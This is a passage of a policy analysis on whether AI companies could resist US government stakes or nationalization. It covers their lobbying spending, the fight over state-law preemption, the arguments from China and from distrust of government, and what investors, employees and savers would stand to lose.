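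People also move between the industry and the government. David Sacks was a technology investor when he became Trump's AI adviser, and he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta made a former Trump adviser its president and OpenAI hired another to lead its energy policy. In March 2026 Trump named Marc Andreessen to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also got seats.

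Gifts help executives get a hearing. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Zuckerberg and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and that Tools for Humanity, a startup Altman co-founded, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million. Government contracts give companies less reliable influence. An agency that depends on a company's models has a reason to keep the company healthy, but it can also threaten to cancel the contract, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

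### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter. The 2024 totals come mainly from *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), and the 2025 totals mainly from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Anthropic's 2025 figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Most of the 2026 figures are the sum of Fortune's (2026) first-quarter numbers and Issue One's second-quarter numbers.

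| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $24.3 million | $26.29 million | About $19 million by September |
| Nvidia | $640,000 | $4.95 million | About $2.6 million by June |
| Anthropic | $720,000 | $3.1 million | $3.5 million by June |
| OpenAI | $1.76 million | $2.99 million | $2.2 million by June |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $1.8 million | Over $2.4 million by September | – |

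Meta's 2026 total includes the $5.9 million it spent in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The 2024 figure for Andreessen Horowitz comes from The American Bazaar. Andreessen Horowitz's 2025 figure adds more than $1 million for the third quarter to the amounts for the first two quarters in Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025). Issue One's 2026 counts don't cover the firm.

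OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent 23 percent more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group POGO. POGO puts the third-quarter total at about $7.5 million, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. The companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have counted the fees of outside lobbying firms twice, since a company's own total should already include them. Its growth rate is therefore more useful than its dollar figures.

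The five companies' reported spending in 2025 was small, at less than 1 percent of the $5.33 billion that LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* gives for all federal lobbying that year. The $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent attacking Alex Bores would have covered almost three years of OpenAI's lobbying at the 2025 rate. Many other interests also lobby on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI in 2025. Some of them represent opponents of the AI companies, such as the record industry.

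Little of this lobbying seems to have been about public ownership. Sanders introduced his bill 12 days before the second quarter ended, so the filings for July to September were the first to cover a full quarter of possible lobbying on it. Reporters covering the 2026 filings highlighted export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards for Anthropic, and copyright, energy and infrastructure for OpenAI. They also listed antitrust for the third quarter. They did not mention the Sanders bill or government stakes.

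Lobbying filings would probably miss the most important conversations. Federal law doesn't count people as lobbyists if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the time they work for a client, which leaves out most chief executives. Altman's talks with Trump about a 5 percent stake may not appear in any report.

### The fight over state AI laws

The industry's main request since 2025 has been preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all complained that differing state laws would be too hard to comply with. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's large tax-and-spending bill. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, so conditions were about as favorable as the industry could expect.

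The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Objections from Senate Republicans had doomed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. The vote exaggerates the opposition, though, because senators who can see that they are going to lose often join the winning side. The Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025) notes that Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the only senator who didn't vote for removal. So Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and an ally of the industry, must have voted for it, yet he later began drafting a bill with much the same aim as the ban.

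The industry then tried to build public support. Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, prepared a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign to promote federal rules in place of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Late in 2025, at Trump's urging, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but this attempt failed too.

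In December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and gave Sacks a leading role. A president can't cancel a state law, though Issue One calls the order a moratorium on AI regulation. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law, and Congress had passed no general AI law that state laws could conflict with. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), thought it far from certain that the effort would succeed.

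The states kept legislating. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, and Illinois passed the country's first law requiring annual independent safety audits of the leading AI laboratories, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the White House had offered Congress federal rules on online safety in exchange for preemption of state laws, but that there was no deal by July.

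So the industry got the president to promise lawsuits but didn't get a preemption law from Congress. It had other successes with the White House. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and relaxed the limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China. Issue One reported that the White House also intervened in 2026 so that Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wouldn't have to testify at a Senate hearing on child safety.

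### Whether donations bought these results

The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, argued in September 2026 that the AI industry had gained influence over policy by spending heavily on Trump's incoming administration, starting in late 2024. It said these "investments generated clear 'returns'" and that the industry then turned to Congress. It groups AI companies with the oil, drug and crypto companies that came before them.

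AI companies gave money to Trump before he adopted policies they favored, but the timing would be the same if he had already agreed with them. He repealed Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, a few weeks after Altman's inaugural gift. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, so the gift can't explain it.

Nvidia's lobbying spending rose nearly eightfold in 2025, and the government relaxed the chip limits twice that year, but lobbying may not be the reason. Nvidia still spent much less than the other technology giants, as Axios pointed out at the time. Huang also met Trump repeatedly, and most of the industry depends on Nvidia's chips. Either fact would help explain why Trump listened.

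Anthropic is the clearest counterexample. Its quarterly lobbying spending grew about sixfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Trump still cut off its federal business in February 2026, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it in June. Giving the money to MAGA Inc. instead might not have helped, because Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms would probably have caused a fight anyway. Donations from Altman and the Brockmans didn't stop Washington from delaying GPT-5.6.

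The December order is better evidence of influence, because it connects a particular firm to the contents of a policy. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on the executive branch, cites a Bloomberg report that Andreessen Horowitz helped shape the order. But the report doesn't show that money secured the access. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, advising on policy and hiring. He gave $3 million to MAGA Inc. the following spring. He had also supported Trump during the 2024 campaign, so it's hard to separate the effects of his money, his opinions and his company.

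If donations alone bought these policies, a rich company could protect itself from nationalization under almost any president. If the policies came mostly from shared opinions and personal ties to officials such as Sacks, who has already left his post, that protection could disappear when a new president takes office or the current one changes his mind.

### Blocking a bill and passing one

The companies' failure to win preemption is weak evidence about whether they could stop nationalization. They had to win at every stage in Congress to get preemption, but they could stop a bill like Sanders's at any one of them.

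The people who defended the state laws are a more useful comparison. They have preserved existing policy since May 2025 against a rich industry, a president who wanted preemption and a Congress led by his party. In Baumgartner and colleagues' study, however, defenders of existing policy usually failed when the administration was pushing for change. AI companies fighting nationalization would also be defending existing policy, but with far more money. Some of the Republicans who protected state laws from federal preemption would probably also oppose giving the federal government half of OpenAI.

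The companies might not have the public behind them, though. Most Americans want AI regulated, which put them on the side of those who defeated preemption, and Verasight's poll suggests that most would also initially disagree with the companies about public ownership.

The preemption fight also shows how a measure's supporters can avoid some of the usual obstacles. The House approved the ban as part of a huge budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. A future majority could try the same with a tax payable in stock. The companies would then have to get the tax removed from a bill the majority badly wanted to pass.

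Trump's response when Congress refused him is probably more worrying for AI companies. He issued an executive order, which had limited effect because he needed the courts to strike down other governments' laws. A president who wanted shares in AI companies could bargain with them directly, as Trump did with Intel, and the companies would then need allies in the White House more than in Congress.

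### A Democratic Congress from January 2027

Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Cruz will lose control of the Senate Commerce Committee, and a preemption law on the industry's terms will become very unlikely. The new chairs will also be able to subpoena executives, so a call from the White House may no longer keep Zuckerberg away from a hearing.

Their first plans concern regulation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in 2026 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would set safety and transparency requirements for AI developers, which Trahan says "once felt like the best we could hope for". She is now strengthening it so that outside evaluators could work inside the largest laboratories and the government could pause a model whose developer hadn't done enough to prevent a catastrophe. Companies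 might dislike such a law, but it would not take their shares.

If Democrats did turn to public ownership, Trump's veto would be the companies' main protection, because overriding it takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He would very likely veto the Sanders bill. He might accept a small, nonvoting government stake, since he has already praised the idea and Democrats could offer him one as part of a larger deal.

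Lobbyists would then work on the details, which Culpepper's theory suggests they influence best. Issue One describes Meta trying something similar with the Kids Online Safety Act by seeking a clause to give the industry immunity from lawsuits over child safety.

Trump leaves office in January 2029. If a president who favored public ownership replaced him while Democrats still held Congress, the companies would lose both the protection of a presidential veto and most of their present access to the White House. Forty-one senators could still block most bills, but not a tax in a budget bill.

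## Competition with China and distrust of government as arguments against takeover

Legislators who vote against a public stake in AI companies need a better public justification than protecting shareholders, and the industry and its allies offer two. The first is that a takeover would help China, and the second is that a government that owned AI could use it to spy on citizens and control what they read. AI companies have made the China argument since at least early 2025, but nearly always against regulation. The argument about government abuse comes mostly from think tanks and David Sacks, who direct it at public ownership itself.

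### The argument from China

Applied to nationalization, the argument makes four claims:

1. The country that leads in AI will have the most economic and military power.
2. The United States leads because its private companies compete with one another.
3. State ownership would slow those companies down.
4. China would keep going, so nationalizing the American companies would help it take the lead.

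OpenAI (2025) made the first two claims in a March submission to the White House, which was then writing a national AI plan. The company said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It wanted the federal government to override state AI laws (legislators had proposed 781 that year) and to protect companies' ability to train models on copyrighted work. Fortune (2025) noted the submission's "frequent invocations of China".

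Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had made a similar case a month earlier. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025), written for the firm, argued that differing state laws would slow American developers until users turned to products from countries like China and Russia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that November that China was going to win the AI race and partly blamed new state rules. Nvidia has also argued that limits on its chip sales to China help Chinese chipmakers.

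Industry-funded political groups made the same point more briefly, as Leading the Future did in its launch statement and its ad for Chris Gober. All these examples concern regulation, trade or a particular election. Hardly anyone in Washington was proposing public ownership in 2025, so the companies had no reason to argue against it.

The clearest example of an industry group using competition with China to argue against government ownership comes from NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. Its *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* responds to reports that the Trump administration wanted stakes in AI laboratories. It argues that private companies can change strategy overnight while the government moves slowly, and that "we cannot out-nationalize a totalitarian state". OpenAI can't easily make the same argument, because it is offering the government a stake.

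### How the argument can support a takeover

The first claim also gives the state a reason to want control. Governments don't usually leave decisive weapons in private hands. Leopold Aschenbrenner's view of AI and China is much like the one in OpenAI's submission, but he predicts a government project. On the left, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't hold. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator titled a position paper *The National Security Case for Public AI*, and the paper's definition of public AI, as quoted in Lockwood's notes, includes publicly owned and operated computing, data and model development.

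Perault's favorite comparison has the same weakness. He points out that Texas and California didn't set America's policy in the space race. The federal government did, but it also ran the program through NASA, a public agency that hired private contractors. Someone persuaded by the comparison could reasonably ask for a similar agency to run AI development.

The companies have also used competition with China to ask for public help. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to help with energy for data centers, citing the need to keep the country's lead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an arms race gets AI companies government support and protects them from regulation. But that support can give a government bargaining power, as it did when the administration exchanged Intel's subsidies for shares. A company that asks for help because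 AI is vital to the nation will also find it harder to argue against partial public ownership.

### Speed, secrecy and security

So the argument depends mostly on the third claim, that public ownership would slow AI down, and by how much. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. If public ownership made their progress 10 percent slower and China's stayed the same, they would lose the lead after about five years. If it made their progress 50 percent slower, they would lose it in one year. A lead of L months lasts L/s months when the leader slows by a fraction s. This calculation may exaggerate the danger, since Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down too.

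NetChoice gives no estimate of the slowdown. The government has sometimes built new technology very quickly. For example, it tested an atomic bomb less than four years after the full-scale effort began. But that was a new project with one clear goal, which is quite different from taking over several companies that are already competing.

China's record supports NetChoice's argument less than it seems to. OpenAI's submission lists the Chinese state's "ability to quickly marshal resources" as an advantage and describes DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had alarmed Washington, as state-subsidized and state-controlled. If that description is right, state direction didn't stop DeepSeek from nearly catching up with American companies, though catching up is usually easier than leading. But DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, so its success is weak evidence about state ownership either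 way.

Some supporters of a takeover want AI to slow down. Sanders wants the public's directors to be able to block harmful projects, so his bill would probably delay some work by design. A 5 percent stake without votes would have almost no direct effect on speed. Researchers might also leave, and the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* warns that the best might go abroad. Departures are more plausible under the Sanders bill, which would halve the value of employees' shares, than after a small donation of stock.

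Aschenbrenner argues for a government project largely because of the danger that Chinese spies will steal from private laboratories. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026) presents its co-founder's view that it was always a "delusion" to expect secrecy from Google and OpenAI, given how many Chinese citizens work there. He says the Biden administration's preference for closed models, which he compares to the Manhattan Project, let DeepSeek's freely available models spread. The nationality of employees doesn't show that any of them passed on secrets. If Horowitz is still right that the companies can't keep secrets, a secret government project loses much of its purpose, but private companies can't protect a lead for long either. Government control doesn't guarantee secrecy, since Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project.

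Security Boulevard's *Senator Sanders Wants to Own AI Companies* (2026) argues that a 50 percent public stake would itself create "a national security catastrophe". A commission with directors at every large AI company would certainly attract foreign spies. Whether it would make security worse depends on how well the companies protect their models now, and neither side offers good evidence on that.

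The government may also have less need to own AI than it had to own the bomb. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract that didn't explicitly forbid mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, according to Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026), OpenAI agreed to supply the military. With several companies competing, an administration that can't get what it wants from one can often buy it from another. A president would have more reason to take over the companies if all of them refused, or if only one had good enough AI.

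The fourth claim, that China wouldn't slow down, is also open to doubt. Chris Lehane, who signed OpenAI's 2025 submission, later suggested using America's lead to build a global system for governing AI that might include China. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* welcomes the idea, and warns that if the United States treats AI only as something to deny China, Beijing will see any link between American laboratories and their government as an attempt at containment. Nationalization would be the closest such link, so it could make an agreement harder to reach. That is a better argument against nationalization than the claim that nobody can stop the race.

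### How well the China argument has worked

Trahan replies most directly to the industry. California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026, and the state is still home to many of the world's top AI companies. She concludes that state safety laws have not ended America's lead, and suggests that they help by building public trust.

Eleven months is a short trial, and the location of a company's head office doesn't measure its progress against Chinese rivals. Still, the example counts against the position she attributes to the Trump administration, that the US would lose its lead under even basic transparency rules. It doesn't show that public ownership would be harmless, because publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, as California requires, burdens a company much less than giving up half its shares.

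The argument has also often failed to persuade. The industry and the White House used it to support preemption, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. In the Fox News poll, only 2 in 10 voters chose speed even when the question mentioned China. The vote and the poll were about regulation and pace, and legislators might take the danger more seriously if a bill threatened the companies' ownership. But Trump wants to beat China and still likes the idea of public stakes. Cappelletti and Kim report that his administration considered taking over Spirit Airlines in 2026, so a general appeal to free enterprise probably won't stop him.

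### The fear of government AI

Sacks has made the argument from distrust of government most vividly. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he warned in June that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. Many conservatives fear that a digital currency issued by the central bank would let officials monitor and control spending. Sacks told them to worry more about a central government AI, which he said could rewrite history, enforce political conformity, watch Americans on a huge scale, and give benefits only to people who behaved as officials wished. In his view, beating China in the AI race wouldn't really be a win if America ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

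Sacks assumes that the government would be alarmingly good at using AI, whereas the argument from China depends on the government being bad at running it. NetChoice makes both arguments in the same article. They don't quite contradict each other, because a government could be slow to build new models but very effective at misusing the ones it already had.

Adam Thierer makes the most detailed case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer treats equity stakes as "soft" nationalization. He argues that officials would pick which companies and technical methods to support, and that companies would then put more effort into pleasing politicians than competing. He cites reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that state-owned companies suffer from political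 interference and remain vulnerable to being used as "conduits for political finance, patronage" and private enrichment.

Two of his other examples concern regulators of private companies. The Civil Aeronautics Board set American airlines' routes and prices, and protected them from competition so thoroughly that its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, helped abolish it. More recently, Brendan Carr, who heads the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licenses because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. The government doesn't own those broadcasters, so Carr's threats are a stronger warning about the permits in the Sanders–Casar bill than about a public fund that holds shares but can't vote them.

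The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* tries to close this gap. The institute, which campaigns for deregulation, argues that government participation in profits "inevitably becomes government participation in direction", and that the greatest danger is an AI "aligned with political power". The first claim is too strong, because the government already shares in companies' profits through corporate tax without running most of them.

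Both sides cite U.S. Steel. Thierer complains that the administration used its special stake, the golden share, to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Supporters of public equity praise the administration for making the company reopen a unionized plant there. The government's power over the company came from the golden share's veto, and a small share in the profits needn't bring the same power.

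### Surveillance through contracts

A government can use an AI company's models for surveillance without owning shares in the company. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the administration moved to label it a "supply-chain risk". OpenAI's contract allows all lawful uses but cites existing surveillance laws and bars mass domestic surveillance. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, conceded that the company couldn't stop an agency from buying commercial data, such as phone locations. Kahn reports that Anthropic was particularly worried about the military using AI to analyze such data.

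Outsiders would also struggle to discover such uses. Guariglia (2026), in a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that government secrecy keeps people from suing over AI surveillance. Public ownership could make this better or worse, depending on whether the public's directors had to report to Congress and how much of their work the government could classify.

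A private company can refuse government demands, as Anthropic did, though refusing hurt it considerably. If officials controlled the board, they could replace a chief executive who refused. This is probably the best part of Sacks's argument, but refusal offers only modest protection when a competitor can sign a similar contract the same day. Altman said he was terrified both of AI companies that act as if they have more power than the government and of a government that decides mass domestic surveillance is acceptable.

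### The case for a public vote

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker (2026) of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, defend public stakes in AI companies. They want the government to have the control that critics fear. They consider money a fairly small part of the case, because AI might be a bubble and they expect dividends of only tens of billions of dollars a year even at 2026 valuations. But voters can't choose OpenAI's directors or decide whether its data centers run on gas or wind, and a public shareholder with votes and board seats could influence both.

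They also reply to the charge that government is slow. Grants, loans and antitrust cases can take years, whereas a government can buy shares as fast as any investor. President Biden's Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund took two years to commit its grants, and Trump then killed the program before recipients received the money. Equity can therefore be a quick way to make policy, but this doesn't address NetChoice's concern about how fast the companies would develop AI after the government bought shares.

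Their foreign examples include Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which uses its votes to limit executives' pay and to press more than 7,000 companies to reach net zero emissions by 2050. Norway's fund is less threatening than Sanders's would be because it invests abroad and usually owns a small part of each company. The Sanders fund would own half of each company, and the same government regulates those companies and buys from them.

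Wilkins and Tucker admit that an American government might use its shares badly. A cautious administration might never vote against management, and Trump's might push companies to enrich his family. Public stakes could also give companies more reason to spend money on elections. They propose that Congress oversee the government's votes as it oversees regulations, and that campaign finance and the courts be reformed. Congress would have to do this well before the fund started voting, and companies would lobby hard over the details.

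Wilkins and Tucker argue that supporters should not wait for a government they trust, and cite the Reconstruction Finance Corporation as a precedent. Congress created this federal lender under President Hoover in 1932 as a limited form of Depression relief, and Franklin Roosevelt's administration later expanded it to pay for housing, infrastructure and war production. The precedent is encouraging for them but would worry an AI company considering giving up 5 percent, because it suggests that a modest public holding can become a much more ambitious one under the next president.

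### Passive shares and controlling shares

The objections don't apply equally to every kind of public stake. A passive share here means a donated, nonvoting stake of about 5 percent, roughly what OpenAI has discussed. A controlling share means half the stock, with voting rights and directors on the board, as in the Sanders bill.

| Objection | Passive share | Controlling share |
|---|---|---|
| It would slow development and help China | Very little direct effect | Likely to some degree, partly on purpose |
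| Officials could use AI for censorship or surveillance | No new legal power, though they could apply informal pressure | Directors could remove executives who refused |
| The state would favor the companies it owns | Applies | Applies more strongly |
| Taxpayers would have to rescue failing companies | Applies, because voters would own shares | Applies more strongly |
| The public would waste money buying shares | Doesn't apply to a donation | Doesn't apply to a tax paid in stock |

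Critics often object to spending taxpayer money on shares even when the government wouldn't be buying them. NetChoice tells Washington not to "play venture capitalist with taxpayer money", but the talks with OpenAI concerned shares that companies would hand over voluntarily. The People's Policy Project (2026) found that the most common misunderstanding of the Sanders tax was that it involved a purchase. The Project estimates that the tax would transfer more than $1 trillion in stock from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI business alone.

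Favoritism is the objection that still applies most strongly if the government's shares carry no votes, because the government would still gain from a higher share price. NetChoice fears that regulators would protect today's leading laboratories from startups. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, think companies are willing to give up stock because they expect to get back more than its value in favorable policy. They would prefer that the government tax AI companies' energy use and run its own AI systems.

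Thierer also objected to the 5 percent proposal when news of it broke. R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* warns of favoritism, political influence over what models write, and bailouts if an AI bubble bursts. To influence what models write, officials would need some influence over the company, and a passive share adds little to what they already have as regulators and customers. His case against a small stake is therefore strongest on favoritism, bailouts, and the chance that a later government would demand voting rights.

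In Congress, distrust of government could be a more useful argument for the companies than competition with China. A Democrat may not want Trump to control OpenAI, and a Republican has to consider that the next Democratic president would inherit whatever Trump acquires. No vote on public ownership has tested this. The companies would also have to explain why they trust the government to use their models in classified military networks but not to own them.

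## Whether investors and rival companies would stand together

Arguments against public ownership would carry more weight in Congress if the whole industry made them. The theory that companies can block nationalization assumes the industry would unite, but a takeover would hurt some of the companies' owners, lenders and suppliers much more than others. People connected with OpenAI and Anthropic also funded opposite sides of the fight over regulation in 2026.

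### Who would lose from a takeover

Filings for Anthropic's initial public offering show that Amazon holds 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values these stakes at about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. If the government took half of Anthropic without paying, Amazon and Google would together lose about $154 billion.

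| Group | What it could lose | How it could resist |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Valuable shares and a very large customer | Lobbying, and control of the computers that laboratories rent |
| Chip suppliers | Shares, loans and future orders | Lobbying, and deciding who gets scarce chips |
| Venture capital firms | Shares in laboratories and startups | Election spending and access to officials |
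| Employees | Shares that make up much of their pay | Quitting |
| Pension and index funds | A small part of many people's savings | Lawsuits and appeals to savers |
| Foreign state funds | Shares in several laboratories | Diplomatic pressure, and refusing to invest more |

The strongest threat here is probably that researchers would quit. Investors have already handed over their money, but a government that took a laboratory and lost its researchers would be left with models that go out of date within months. Fortune (2026) expected Anthropic's flotation to make hundreds of its employees millionaires, which would give them a strong reason to resent a takeover. The owners of Peru's largest bank used employees differently in 1987, selling them shares to obstruct a takeover.

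Foreign state funds have less influence in Washington. Singapore's GIC has invested in Anthropic and Abu Dhabi's MGX in OpenAI. Neither can donate to American campaigns, but their governments could raise nationalization in trade or defense talks.

Suppliers have mixed interests. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). It has also offered to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion at 9 percent interest to rent chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Losing half of its shares would cost Broadcom about $500 million. If Anthropic had borrowed the full amount, Broadcom would care far more about getting the loan back than about the shares, and it might even think a company half owned by the government was more likely to repay.

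Broadcom has a better reason to fight the Sanders bill, because the tax would also take half of the chip and data center businesses. Suppliers would lose much less under a bill that covered only the laboratories. The sponsors could therefore split the industry by leaving suppliers out, but the public would then get a much smaller fund.

### Andreessen Horowitz as investor and donor

Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, xAI and many smaller AI companies. A venture capital firm invests mostly other people's money and typically keeps about 20 percent of the profit. If it buys shares for $1 billion and they rise to $10 billion, the profit is $9 billion and the firm keeps $1.8 billion. If the government took half the shares, the profit would fall to $4 billion and the firm's portion to $800 million. That 56 percent loss gives the firm's partners an even stronger motive to resist than their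 clients have.

The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, are also the largest donors to Leading the Future. They gave in two equal installments, in August 2025 and February 2026, and the Brockmans gave in September 2025, according to Citation Needed. All of them gave before Sanders announced his plan in June 2026, so the money was meant to fight regulation rather than public ownership.

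The firm's interests differ somewhat from OpenAI's. Many startups would fall below the Sanders bill's threshold of $200 million in yearly AI revenue, and some compete with the large AI labs. But venture capital depends on a few startups becoming enormous, and the tax would take half of a startup just as it became valuable.

### The flotations

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It raised $81.3 billion, passing the record $75 billion that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised in June. The shares opened at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at $88.91 the next day.

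OpenAI is still private. In September Altman said it would not go public in 2026, citing the need to work on safety and with governments (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Since then it has struggled to raise money privately. It wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because of weak interest (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

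Going public could protect a company by turning voters into shareholders. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the offered shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). That is about $16.3 billion of stock. If the average buyer spent $5,000, there would be about 3.3 million buyers, or roughly one American adult in 80. Each would lose $2,500 if the government took half the company, which is enough to make them angry, but they would be a small share of voters.

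A stock market listing also has a drawback for owners, because it gives the government a market price to work from. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors valued OpenAI at $1.2 trillion in September, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. If the government took half of OpenAI and had to pay for it, the two sides would start $150 billion apart, whereas a court valuing Anthropic could begin with its share price.

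The government couldn't get control of Anthropic just by buying its shares. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. The government would need the founders and the trust to agree, or a law or order that overrode them.

### What a typical saver has at stake

Most savers who own AI stocks will hold them through funds. Index funds buy whatever companies their index includes. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), SpaceX's IPO would show how new rules for adding companies to indexes worked.

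A hypothetical saver has $50,000 in a retirement account, with $30,000 of it in a fund that tracks the whole American stock market. This example assumes the market is worth $75 trillion. The saver's exposure depends on which companies the government takes half of and on whether the index counts all of a company's shares or only those available to the public.

| What the government takes half of | Portion of the fund | Saver's holding | Saver's loss |
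|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if the index counts only the $81.3 billion of shares sold in the flotation | 0.11% | $33 | $16 |
| Anthropic, if the index counts the whole company | 2% | $600 | $300 |
| $14 trillion of AI businesses, as in the Sanders bill | 18.7% | $5,600 | $2,800 |

Few savers would notice the loss from Anthropic alone. Its share price fell 20 percent between the first trade and the next day's close without any government intervention. The $2,800 loss is more serious, though probably overstated, since some of the businesses aren't on the stock market. Opponents of the Sanders bill could still use the figure in advertising, and the bill's breadth would again help them.

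Supporters could answer that the saver would also get an equal claim on a $7 trillion public fund, worth about $20,600 per American. On these assumptions, only people with more than about $220,000 in American shares would lose more than they gained. But nobody could sell their part of the fund, while savers would see the loss in their retirement accounts immediately. People with large accounts also tend to be older and to vote, so they might have a disproportionate influence on an election.

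### When owners might welcome a takeover

Investors resist a takeover when they expect to do better without one, which depends heavily on the share price. For example, a government offer of $40 a share for all of Anthropic would cover Amazon's 1.94 billion shares.

| Share price before the offer | Market value of Amazon's shares | Government's payment | Amazon's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $88.91 | $172.5 billion | $77.6 billion | Loss of $94.9 billion |
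| $40 | $77.6 billion | $77.6 billion | None |
| $15 | $29.1 billion | $77.6 billion | Gain of $48.5 billion |

At the November price, Amazon would probably fight the offer in court and in Congress, but after a crash to $15 it might lobby for the same offer. The government wouldn't have to offer that much after a crash, since compensation for taking property is normally its market value, but it might pay extra to avoid years of lawsuits.

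Owners could also disagree after a crash. A price of $15 might mean that most investors see a one-in-six chance of the shares returning to $90 and expect them to be worthless otherwise. A founder who thinks the chance is one in two would value a share at $45 and turn down $40. The founders could use their special share to block a voluntary sale that most outside investors wanted.

In an August essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. They think the markets could do so because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and perform much alike, while open-source and Chinese developers give away models only a few months behind. The government would split each company in two. One part would develop AI as a national laboratory overseen by Congress.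 The other would run the computers like a public water or electricity utility, often under local or regional ownership.

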